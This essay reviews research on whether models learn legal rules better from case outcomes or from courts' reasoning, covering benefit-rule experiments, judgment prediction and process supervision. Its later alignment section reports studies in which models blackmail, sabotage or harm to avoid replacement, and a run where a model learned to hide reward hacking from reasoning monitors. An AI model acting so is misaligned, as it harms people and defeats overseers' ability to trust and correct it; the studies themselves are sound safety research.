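Twelve features describe a claimant's position under these conditions. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant features to test whether a network could distinguish them from the relevant ones. He trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of units between the input and the output), using only the features and outcomes of 2,400 cases. The claimant was eligible in half of these cases. On 2,000 new cases, the networks were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time, respectively.

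He then made test cases that met every condition except possibly the first, and varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers awarded the benefit at almost any age. The third network's decisions depended somewhat on age and sex, but it awarded the benefit to people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. It also had the lowest accuracy of the three. None of the networks had learned the condition about distance, and all treated it as met.

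Bench-Capon's explanation is arithmetical. He had designed 200 of the 1,200 ineligible cases to fail each condition, and had filled in the other features at random. Suppose that such a case has an even chance of failing any other given condition too. A network that has learned k conditions, and treats the rest as met, will then wrongly award the benefit in

200 × (6 − k) / 2^k

cases. With four conditions that is 25 cases out of 2,400, an accuracy of 98.95%. Even three conditions give about 97%.

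To test this explanation, he generated ineligible cases that each failed exactly one condition, so a network could not reject them based on any other condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that applied four conditions perfectly would have scored 83%, so these networks were also making other mistakes.

Bench-Capon also got broadly the same results in versions with blurred thresholds, which matters because the law is rarely as sharp as this rule.

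### More data and better-chosen data

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software. They added training sets of 50,000 cases to check whether the original networks had seen too few, and built large test sets for the two conditions those networks had missed. The table gives the range of average accuracy across the three networks after training on ordinary cases, in which an ineligible claimant may fail several conditions.

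| Test | 2,400 training cases | 50,000 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 98.9–99.0% | 99.8% |
| Ineligible cases fail exactly one condition | 71.0–72.6% | 81.0–83.5% |
| Only age and gender matter | 50.5–53.2% | 60.2–65.0% |
| Only patient type and distance matter | 50.0–50.1% | 64.2–66.5% |

The networks trained on 2,400 cases had learned essentially nothing about distance, since awarding the benefit to everyone would score 50% on the last test. Training on twenty times as much data brought accuracy on ordinary test cases close to perfect, but at least a third of the answers on the two targeted tests were still wrong.

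More data helped so little because very few ordinary cases carry any information about the missing conditions. Random claimants fail the contribution and capital tests more often than Bench-Capon's figure of one half. If each yes-or-no feature is true half the time, a claimant designed to fail on age or distance meets the other four conditions only about 1.4% of the time. Those four conditions alone therefore account for the outcomes of all but five or six of 2,400 training cases, and all but about 120 of 50,000.

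To fix this, Bench-Capon retrained the networks on cases in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%, but the other two scored about 98% on the harder test. These two now reproduced the five-year gap between men and women, though they awarded the benefit 15 years too early, at 45 for women and 50 for men. Their output also changed at a distance of about 40 miles instead of 50.

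On the ordinary test, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25%, the same as before. Someone who saw only that score would not have known that the network now followed the rule much more closely.

In the replication, the same change with 2,400 cases raised accuracy on the two aimed tests by roughly 30 percentage points but slightly lowered it on ordinary cases. With 50,000 cases, the networks scored about 98% on the harder test and placed the age thresholds at 60 and 65. Steging and colleagues also tried a simpler benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant features. The networks learned both conditions almost perfectly, even from ordinary cases. This showed that they were capable of learning the conditions and that the main obstacle had been the original training data.

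These results partly support each side of the debate. A high score on typical cases is weak evidence that a model has learned the rule, but a model can learn much more of the rule from outcomes if the cases are close to the rule's boundaries. The decisions on Pell and Reyes are a legal example, since the main difference between the cases is that Reyes told his client about the commission and she agreed.

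Real cases may resemble the second training set more than the first. Bench-Capon suggests that people seldom claim a benefit they have no hope of getting, so most unsuccessful claimants probably fail on only one or two conditions. The same may be true of lawsuits, because lawyers talk clients out of hopeless ones. But this assumes that claimants have some idea of the conditions. A developer who doesn't know the rule also can't check whether most of the unsuccessful cases in the data fail on only one or two conditions.

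Bench-Capon needed to know the rule's conditions to build the better training set, and in real law much of that knowledge comes from judicial opinions. This is a point in favor of training on reasoning, though a developer could also look for pairs of similar cases with different outcomes without knowing why the outcomes differ.

Explanations may be a more efficient remedy. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) describes later projects that used the same invented benefit. In one of them, an expert explained to a rule-learning program why particular cases it had misclassified should fail. After six explanations, the program's rules were very accurate, and their only flaw was a slightly wrong distance threshold. Six explanations is far fewer than 50,000 outcomes, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the program was a different kind of learner and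 the expert already knew the answer. Another program reached high accuracy with a theory that left out the contributions altogether, so which condition goes missing depends partly on the learner.

### A real statute

Steging and colleagues ran a similar test on two articles of the Dutch civil code. Under these articles, a person who commits an unlawful act must repair the damage if the act can be imputed to him, meaning that it was his fault or he is answerable for it by law or common opinion. There are exceptions, such as a ground of justification. The researchers reduced the articles to five conditions and ten yes-or-no features. The ten features give 1,024 possible cases, and the defendant must pay in 112 of them.

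Networks trained on 5,000 cases made few or no errors, but those cases covered practically every combination, so a lookup table would do as well. Networks trained on 500 cases saw only about 35% of the combinations and still scored 98% to 99% on the ordinary test. They scored 91% to 94% on cases where only imputability was in doubt.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the act is imputable in 112 of the 128 test cases, so a network that always treated it as imputable would score 87.5%. Steging and colleagues report that the networks wrongly found a duty to pay in 87.5% of the other 16 cases, but their accuracy figures imply a lower share, between half and three quarters. On either figure, the networks had mostly failed to learn a condition that the statute states expressly.

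The ordinary test could hardly have revealed this, because imputability alone decides the result in only those 16 of the 1,024 possible cases. A network can ignore imputability and still be right in 98.4% of all possible cases, even though it is the only condition that matters for a defendant who was not to blame.

### Facts written after the decision

The networks in these experiments received ready-made features. Datasets of real cases mostly use the court's own account of the facts, which can reveal its decision.

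*Legal Fact Prediction* divides a trial into two tasks for the judge, determining the facts from the evidence and then applying the law to them. A model that reads the judge's findings only has to do the second. In *Marsh v. Pell*, it doesn't have to decide whether Pell was telling the truth about the commission, or to separate the commission from the hundreds of other things that happened between Pell and Marsh. The judge has already left most of those out, which is like removing most of Bench-Capon's 52 irrelevant features.

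The wording can also give away the result. F1 scores from the employment study by Watson and colleagues show how much a classifier depends on the 200 phrases suspected of doing this. The scores are averaged over wins, losses and other results, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Phrases available to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| All in training, suspect ones removed from the test | 60.9 |
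| Suspect ones removed from training and test | 61.6 |
| Only the 200 suspect ones | 56.1 |
| Law PhD students, for comparison | About 51 |

The classifier used the suspect phrases, since its score dropped slightly when they were removed from the test. Training without them recovered about half of that loss. Most of the models also did better on claims where human readers had noticed a hint of the outcome. The exception was a classifier based on single words, probably because hints such as "was unfairly dismissed" take several words.

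A more direct check is to use documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Medvedeva and others, in which models performed worse when trained on such documents. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because early documents can lack facts that came out later and properly influenced the court. Early documents are also rarely available in bulk. Medvedeva and McBride argued in 2023 that relatively few studies of judgment prediction predict future judgments. Most classify decisions that a court has already made and described.

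Another approach keeps the court's text and trains the model to disregard misleading cues in it. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) treats these cues as confounders, which influence both the outcome and the text. For example, if the court wrote longer accounts of the facts when it was about to find a violation, length would predict violations without being a reason for them. The method first uses simple models and a small amount of expert markup to identify distracting attributes. It then applies adversarial training, which generally penalizes a model if a second model can detect the unwanted attribute in the first model's internal representation of the case. An expert has to say which cues are distractions, so this method also adds some knowledge of the reasons to the outcomes.

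Leakage inflates the scores of models trained on outcomes and gives them part of what training on reasoning is supposed to supply. An experiment that adds the court's reasons to court-written facts may therefore find only a small improvement, even if reasons would help a great deal with a case that no court has written up.

### Recognizing the claim without predicting the result

The outcome labels can also be ambiguous. Datasets from the human rights court usually list the articles of the human rights convention that the court found violated. If an article is missing from the list, the court may have found no violation of it, or nobody may have raised it. If most of the claims in the data succeed, a model can therefore do well by recognizing what a case is about.

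In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022) collected the articles that applicants claimed had been violated and tested how well models predicted which claims the court would reject. A standard model had an F1 score of 75.1 for violations but only 10.1 for rejected claims, slightly worse than the 11.1 from random guessing. The researchers then built a model with two parts, one to predict what the lawyers would claim and the other to predict whether the claim would succeed. It scored 24.0 on rejected claims, a big improvement but still poor.

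Rejected claims are the more important test of whether a model has learned the rule. A model that recognizes a dispute about an adviser's loyalty but can't distinguish Pell's case from Reyes's has learned the rule's subject but not its content.

### What precedents add

If outcomes and facts leave part of the rule hidden, the reasoning in earlier cases should help to predict later ones. The comparison of precedents' facts and arguments by Valvoda and colleagues is the best-known attempt to measure this. They used 9,585 judgments of the human rights court that cite at least one other judgment in their collection. The quantity they estimated is mutual information, or how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

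I(O; A | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | A, F).

Here O is the outcome of the new case, F is its facts, and A is the arguments and outcomes of the precedents it cites. H is the uncertainty that remains, which the researchers estimated from the errors of a trained language model. With only the facts of the new case, it was 2.99 nats. The 0.18 nats from the precedents' facts and the 0.31 from their arguments are therefore cuts of only 6% and 10%. (The paper's abstract gives 0.38 nats for arguments, but its detailed results give 0.31.)

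The advantage of arguments over facts varied from right to right. On the right to a fair trial, arguments provided 0.089 nats of information and facts 0.042. On freedom of assembly, facts provided 0.018 nats and arguments none. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that the court has no settled legal test for some of the vaguer rights, so it keeps its decisions consistent by comparing facts. They also mention more mundane explanations, such as the limits of their models.

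The comparison also probably favors arguments, because the precedents were the ones the court cited in the judgment the model was trying to predict. A court cites cases on the articles in dispute, and the arguments in those cases name the articles, while the facts sections never do. The arguments may therefore have helped partly by revealing which articles the new case was about. Both versions of the model also received the precedents' outcomes, which would have revealed some of this anyway.

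Santosh, Haddad and Grabmair (2024), in *ECtHR-PCR*, avoid part of this problem. Their task is to find the earlier judgments that the court cited in a new case, using only the facts of that case as the query. The collection has 15,729 judgments, and each search covers all those that predate the new case. The researchers compared searching only the facts sections of those judgments with searching only the legal sections, which contain the court's reasoning and the relevant domestic law.

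| Search method | Cited cases in top 50, searching facts | Cited cases in top 50, searching legal sections |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 19.5% | 22.7% |
| Neural search, one encoder | 18.9% | 19.2% |
| Neural search, two encoders | 17.0% | 23.7% |

The legal sections did better with all three methods, though only slightly with the second. With two encoders, they even did better than the complete judgments in the top 50, at 23.7% against 20.4%. Santosh and colleagues suggest that this is because the court repeats the important facts when it explains its decision and leaves out the rest. If so, the legal sections may be useful more for their selection of facts than for their arguments. The study also measures which cases a court cites, not what made it decide as it did.

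Both studies present their results as a contest between Lord Halsbury, a British Lord Chancellor, and the jurist Goodhart. They attribute to Halsbury the view that a precedent's arguments bind later courts, and to Goodhart the view that its facts do. The attribution to Halsbury is doubtful. The papers cite *Halsbury's Laws of England*, a legal encyclopedia he edited, but his best-known statement on precedent is closer to the view they attribute to Goodhart. In *Quinn v. Leathem* (1901), he said that the general expressions in a judgment must be read in light of the facts of the case, and that a case "is only an authority for what it actually decides". He denied that a case could be cited for a proposition that seems to follow logically from it.

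The second label is more accurate but still imprecise, because Goodhart counted only the facts that the judge treated as material. If Santosh and colleagues are right about why the legal sections work so well, their result fits Goodhart's theory at least as well as it fits the theory they credit to Halsbury.

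## Process supervision and training on reasons outside law

In court documents, the same judge writes the facts, the reasons and the outcome, so it is hard to isolate what the reasons add. Researchers outside law have more control. In mathematics, they can give models the same problems and grade some models on their answers and others on their steps. In research on AI behavior, they can show two models the same decisions and explain them differently to each.

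### Grading steps in mathematics

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process supervision with outcome training on grade-school math word problems and found similar rates of wrong answers. But to get correct steps as well as correct answers, they needed either human grades for the steps or a learned grader that imitated such grades. They improved on the previous best results, reducing wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7% and, among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

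In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then found that step grades could improve the answers too, using harder problems from mathematics competitions. People labeled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as good, bad or neutral, and the researchers trained a grader on these labels. For each test problem, a model wrote 1,860 solutions and the grader chose one. The chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% when the grader was trained only on final answers.

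Those two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller and fairer comparison. They labeled the same solutions in three ways. In the first two, their large step grader took the place of people, judging each step in one and giving a single verdict on the whole solution in the other. The third way was to check the final answer. Step labels worked best at every amount of data, and checking the final answer worked worst.

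Checking only the final answer to a math problem can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Lightman and colleagues thought their competition problems exaggerated this weakness, so they considered a verdict on the whole solution a more relevant comparison with grading each step. The weakness is worse in law, where only two parties can win and bad reasoning can more easily pick the right one. Grading steps might therefore help more in law than in mathematics, if anyone could do it reliably.

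In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and use of the required format, without grading its reasoning. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its reasoning grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps. DeepSeek's researchers had also tried grading individual steps, but they gave up because it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was right, and models learned to exploit the grader. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the company began training its main model, DeepSeek-R1, with a few thousand readable examples.

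### When outcomes are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why training on answers alone can work. In its setting, each step in a chain earns a reward, but the learner sees only the total. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. For example, if arguments that mention temptation tend to earn high totals whatever else they contain, the learner will give a high reward to the step that mentions temptation.

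The learner can then estimate how well a new way of reasoning would perform. Jia and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of this estimate is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C · log(M/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of chains in the data, M is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new way of reasoning takes a particular step in a particular situation to how often the data contain that step. If C stays the same, a chain twice as long needs eight times as much data for the same accuracy. That is a lot more data, but much better than a requirement that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

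Coverage is the theorem's weak point. Suppose the data consist of ten-step chains, with each step picked at random from two options. A particular chain makes up only one in 1,024 of the data, but a particular step appears half the time. C is therefore only 2, provided that the situation at each step doesn't depend on the earlier choices. For a language model, the situation is normally everything it has written so far, so the last step of a particular chain is as rare as the chain itself, and C is 1,024. The theorem's guarantee is then much weaker, unless many different texts count as the same situation.

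Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies processes in which C does grow exponentially. In his model, each later step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier ones, because a bad start can recover and a good start can go wrong. If each step preserves a share η of the signal, the outcome contains only η^k of the signal about a step that came k steps before it. A learner can then trace outcomes back through roughly

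ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps, where Δ² is the strength of the signal at the start. Emadi gives an example from semiconductor manufacturing, with 10,000 tested wafers, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85. The learner can trace faults back about 47 stages, so a 50-stage production line needs at least one inspection along the way. Testing ten times as many wafers would add only about 14 stages.

Few judicial opinions have close to 47 steps, so length alone should not make outcome training fail in law. But η, the share of the signal that each step preserves, may be much lower in law because bad legal arguments so often lead to the right result. If η were 40%, outcome training with the same amount of data would reach back about eight steps.

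Emadi also criticizes adding up step rewards. A chain of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, earns an average of 99 points out of 100 but is completely correct only 37% of the time. This matters for a legal argument that fails if any step fails, but less for an opinion that gives several independent grounds for the same result, because the result may stand even if one ground is bad.

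In mathematics, rewarding only a model's verdicts has also improved its checking of steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports that after a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained this way on 3,200 solutions, its F1 score at finding the first wrong step in other solutions rose from 60.3 to 85.2. An older model trained on the human step labels from Lightman's project scored 56.5. Improvements were smaller on tasks in which an AI agent uses tools, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%.

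The researchers also derived a condition for this to work. Let X be what the model picks up on first reading a solution, Z its written reasoning, Y the true step labels, and D whether the solution is right. Then

I(Z; Y | X) ≥ H(D | X) − h(e) − H(D | Y, X).

The left side is how much the written reasoning reveals about the steps. The right side is the uncertainty about the verdict on first reading, minus two terms. The first is h(e), the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate e. The second is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if someone knew which steps were valid.

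Suppose both verdicts are equally likely on first reading, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the model ends up wrong 10% of the time, which leaves at most 0.47 bits. In mathematics, the validity of the steps nearly settles the verdict. If only 0.05 bits of doubt remained once the validity of the steps was known, the reasoning would have to contain at least 0.48 bits of information about the steps. In law, someone could know which steps of an argument were valid and still doubt that the court agreed with its conclusion. If that doubt came to 0.6 bits, the right side of the inequality would be negative and the inequality would guarantee nothing. Hints of the outcome in the court's account of the facts would weaken the bound further, because they reduce the uncertainty on first reading.

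### Explaining decisions to a model

Experiments in mathematics test the grading of steps in a model's reasoning. Research on AI behavior is a closer parallel to learning from judicial opinions, because the models learn from good decisions either with or without an explanation.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from acting unethically in fictional dilemmas. In each, the model works as an agent with a strong goal and has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%.

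They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and avoid deception. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only responses in which the assistant behaved well. These responses discussed the ethics of the choice more often, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

In a third dataset, the user rather than the AI faced an ethically difficult situation, and the assistant gave advice. A Claude model drafted and revised the user's messages, wrote a response, and then rewrote the response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. With 3 million tokens, this dataset worked as well as 85 million tokens of the reasoned dilemmas.

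| Training data | Unethical behavior |
|---|---|
| No added training | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behavior with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Good behavior with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, without revising the users' messages | 2% |
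| Advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

The responses in the last row's dataset were already advice, written under an instruction to follow the constitution, yet training on them barely helped. Explanations therefore have to be good ones, which matters for law because judicial opinions vary widely in quality.

Training on the advice dataset also gave the best overall result on a broader test of the models' behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model Anthropic trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Bench-Capon's networks had the same problem with his invented benefit. They scored well on familiar cases without learning the rule.

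The comparison between 15% and 3% doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons, because the added instruction may also have made the assistant act more cautiously or openly, and the filter checked only that the assistant had avoided the unethical option. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that other companies might get different results.

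In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) kept the decisions identical and changed only the explanation. They used midtraining, an extra stage between general training on text and final training on examples of good behavior. In this stage, the model learns from artificial documents about the principles it should follow.

In their simplest experiment, two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, first trained on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then learned the same cheese preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art, clothes and transportation, while the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture.

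The preferences correspond to the adviser cases that fit both the secret-profits rule and the temptation rule, and the documents correspond to the passage on temptation. The experiment shows that an explanation can determine which of two rules a model learns from the same decisions.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem, in which an AI agent discovers that its company may replace it and could prevent this by doing harm. Their documents explained, for instance, why a fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Midtraining combined with examples of good conversations reduced harmful behavior from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%. Neither the documents nor the examples did nearly as well alone. But in the second model, the examples with written reasoning did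 as well as the combination once there were enough of them.

The same researchers compared reasons with more detailed rules by adding either explanations or extra subrules to a set of five rules, keeping the two versions equally long. Both additions reduced harmful behavior, but explanations were better at stopping models from twisting their own rules to justify harm. One model did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations; the other did it 6%, 2% and 0% of the time. A court's reasons may therefore be more useful to a model than a longer and more precise holding.

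### When explanations fail

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One model read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, and another read documents about dispatchers who keep costs down. Both models then learned from the same 8,192 decisions, in which the charter always favored the cheapest crew. When the charter and cost later favored different crews, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. A model may not keep to an explanation, however, once some of the decisions it learns from contradict it.

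The researchers then replaced 164 of the decisions, or 2%, with ones that put cost before the charter. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

This is less strange than the 2% figure makes it sound. The other 8,028 decisions fit both motives equally well, so by Bayes' theorem they leave the odds between the motives unchanged, as the adviser cases did. All 164 decisions that could distinguish the motives favored cost. A lawyer who read 164 decisions contradicting a court's stated reason would also stop relying on it, and courts stopped applying the reasoning of *Shelley v. Kraemer* much sooner. But a small share of mislabeled or badly decided cases could have the same effect, which is a problem for developers.

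Documents also helped less with rules that the decisions never demonstrated. In a version where every decision followed the charter, the decisions used only five of its seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two clauses without worked examples. However, parts of the charter are arbitrary, such as settling ties by registry number, which a model could not derive from any principle. A reason such as temptation might generalize better to cases that nobody has demonstrated.

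The effect of the charter documents also depends on the final stage of training. In one model, they increased charter-following by 34% when it learned by imitating decisions, but by only 8% when it learned by reinforcement. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues ran most experiments only once, and they expect that leading AI companies have better methods. Still, their results are good evidence that a model can learn to recite reasons without acting on them.

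Grading a model's written reasoning can make this problem worse. Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It looked for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a reward without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

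If the 26% increase is in the number of shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only a tenth. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the pressure probably caused the change.

A developer of a legal model could cause the same problem by rewarding reasoning that sounds like a good opinion. If the model favored advisers with expensive lawyers, the reward would teach it to leave out that preference and write about loyalty instead. Training on finished explanations may be safer than grading the private reasoning in which a model works out its decision. Kutasov and colleagues trained on the explanations that users see, with private reasoning turned off.

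### Proof steps and judicial reasons

These results are harder to apply to law because step grading depends on labels that courts seldom provide. Competent mathematicians usually agree on whether a step in a proof is valid, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. The people who labeled steps for Lightman's project also saw many attempts at each problem, including many failures, so they could mark where the reasoning went wrong.

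An opinion contains one line of reasoning, which the court accepted. Nobody publishes alternative opinions in *Marsh v. Pell* with the bad steps marked. A model trained on the opinion gets a worked example, as in the experiments with explained decisions, but learns little about which similar arguments would have failed.

Opinions do include some rejected steps. The court in *Marsh* rejected the fund's good performance as a defense, which amounts to marking that argument wrong. A dissenting judge may also say exactly where the majority went wrong. But the majority thinks the same of the dissent, and there is no answer key to settle the matter. A later court may even adopt the dissent, which would turn a wrong step into a right one, whereas the validity of a step in a proof doesn't change.

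Appeals come closest to providing step labels. Suppose the trial judge had ruled for Pell because Marsh's fund made money, and a higher court reversed because good performance is no defense. Together, the two opinions would contain a bad step, an explanation of the mistake and a replacement. The higher court's view also has legal authority, so a developer has a better reason to use it as a label than to use one expert's opinion.

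In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched 7,351 Chinese trial judgments with the judgments on appeal. The appeal courts reversed 10.7% of the decisions, or about 790. For each reversal, a language model recorded whether the reason was an error of fact, a misapplication of law or a breach of procedure, and people checked the results. Yang and colleagues designed the dataset to test how well models draft appeal judgments, but a developer could also use the reversals to train a grader of legal reasoning.

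That is very few labels compared with Lightman's 800,000. A label such as "misapplication of law" also doesn't identify the faulty sentence, so a developer would have to find it in the appeal judgment. The supply of labels could grow, though. Yang and colleagues cite more than 637,000 reversed or altered judgments in China from 2021 to 2023.

A reversal doesn't always mean the trial judge made a mistake. Chinese appeal courts can consider new evidence, so the judge may have reasoned well from the evidence available at the time. Yang and colleagues record new facts separately, which would let a developer exclude those cases. The labels also cover only cases that someone appealed and that didn't end in a settlement or withdrawal.

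Judgments upheld on appeal are even harder to use. Hutcheson recalled that an appeal court can uphold a judgment while disagreeing with its reasoning. A developer who marked every step of an upheld judgment as correct would teach the model some arguments that the higher court had replaced.

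## Experiments that train models on courts' reasoning

A developer can test whether reasons help by training two copies of a model on the same cases, rewarding one only for matching the court's result and the other for its reasoning as well. Lee, On and colleagues (2025) did this with Korean cases in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. The second copy reasoned better, and it also predicted results better than the copy trained only to predict them. Other studies also report gains from legal reasoning, but most changed something besides the reasoning, and the reasoning often came from another AI model instead of a judge.

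### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

Lee and colleagues used 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts. For each one, they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write a description of the facts and an issue tree, which breaks the dispute into smaller questions and records the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each.

In one case, the beneficiary of a life insurance policy sued the insurer, which had to pay only if the death was an accident, meaning something sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether the death was external depended on whether the insured man had choked or had died of an existing condition. The court dismissed the claim. A model that dismissed it without considering any of these questions would still receive the full outcome reward.

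The issue-tree reward gives up to ten points: five for the correct final order, two for raising the issues the court dealt with, and three for resolving them as the court did. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, with this reward. They trained a second copy with a reward that gave ten points for the correct final order and none for a wrong one. They then scored both copies on 300 other cases using the ten-point scale.

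*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in Chinese law, using the model Qwen3-8B. Legal experts helped the researchers list criteria for a good legal answer. Some criteria cover the answer's elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision), and others cover its reasoning (order, completeness, correctness and lack of repetition). Five small models answered legal questions, and a stronger model or a set of fixed rules scored the answers. The researchers used these scores to train a reward model, which estimates how good an answer is, and then used the reward model to train Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions. They trained a second copy of the model from the same starting point with an outcome reward, given for example for naming the correct charge or amount of money.

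Kang and colleagues ran a third comparison, on Chinese criminal cases. They took a 3-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate written reasoning and compared a reward for outcomes alone with one that also included their scores for complete and consistent reasoning. The table shows the prison-term score, which is 1 for an exact prediction and about 0.61 for one that is off by a sixth.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward | Reward that also covers reasoning |
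|---|---|---|---|
| Korean cases, overall score out of 10 | 4.02 | 4.31 | 4.77 |
| Chinese legal tasks, elements, out of 100 | 60.62 | 60.86 | 66.66 |
| Chinese legal tasks, chain of reasoning, out of 100 | 55.99 | 55.29 | 56.40 |
| Chinese criminal cases, prison terms, out of 1 | 0.391 | 0.466 | 0.501 |

The reward that covers reasoning did better in every row, but each comparison has a weakness.

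In the Korean study, half of the test score is for issues, and only one of the two rewards gave credit for them. It is more telling that the issue-tree copy also got more final orders right, though Lee and colleagues don't say how many more. They ran each version once, and with 300 test cases, chance alone can easily shift the share of correct orders by two or three percentage points.

The issue-tree run also used more computing time. It took 41.6 hours, while the outcome-reward run took 18.6, both on eight high-end processors. With equal computing time, the outcome-reward run could have trained for more than twice as long as it did.

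Part of the issue-tree reward's advantage may also come from giving feedback on more of the training cases, which has little to do with law. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each case (eight in this study) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight get the final order wrong, the outcome reward gives them all zero, even if some were closer than others, while the issue-tree reward can still rank them.

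The cases suited grading by steps. Lee and colleagues excluded judgments that mentioned damages, shared fault or compensation for pain and suffering, because judges have discretion over those. In the remaining cases, the law determines the result once the court has decided the issues, so they resemble mathematics problems more than most litigation does.

The issue-tree reward also had a drawback. The model raised fewer issues after training, and a client might prefer a lawyer who raises doubtful points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid subtle issues because a wrong conclusion on a small question damages the conclusion on the larger one more than omitting that question does.

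In the second study, the two copies learned from different information. The outcome copy had only the correct answers, while the other copy was trained with a reward model that passed on the judgments of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B. Nearly half of the second copy's advantage on legal elements came from financial calculations, where it scored 89.8 and the outcome copy scored 75.8. The outcome copy scored slightly higher on identifying statutes, at 80.5 to 78.6. Cai and colleagues do not report computing costs.

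It's also unclear whether Cai and colleagues' legal criteria caused the improvement. When they used reward models to choose the best of five answers on the same tasks, a general-purpose model scored 68.0 and the one trained on their legal criteria scored 66.3. They did not use the general-purpose model to train Qwen3-8B, so a good general-purpose reward model might have done as well as the legal one.

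The third comparison comes closest to using equal computing, with 49 GPU hours for the outcome-only method and 53 for the full method, which also gives extra weight to legally important passages. But the consistency score gives the model information about outcomes, because it reflects which prison terms are usual for each charge. Better predictions of prison terms are therefore weak evidence for the value of reasons. Both copies had also already trained on written reasoning, so the comparison can't show what a model would learn without any.

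### Gains from checking and from hints

In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 58,130 Hong Kong cases and used it to train Llama 3.1 70B to identify the points in dispute, reason through them in steps and then decide. A second model checks each step, and the system classifies and tries to fix any mistakes found. They report 80.27% agreement with the courts on whether to support the plaintiff's claim, compared with 72.37% for the same model trained to go straight from the facts to the judgment.

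Most of that gain came from the checking. Without it, the system agreed with the courts 74.49% of the time, so training on disputes and reasoning steps accounts for about two of the eight percentage points. The corrections also use tools the simpler model didn't have, such as searches for statutes and similar cases, and short programs that calculate compensation. OpenAI's o1, which had no special training on these cases, reached 77.15% agreement.

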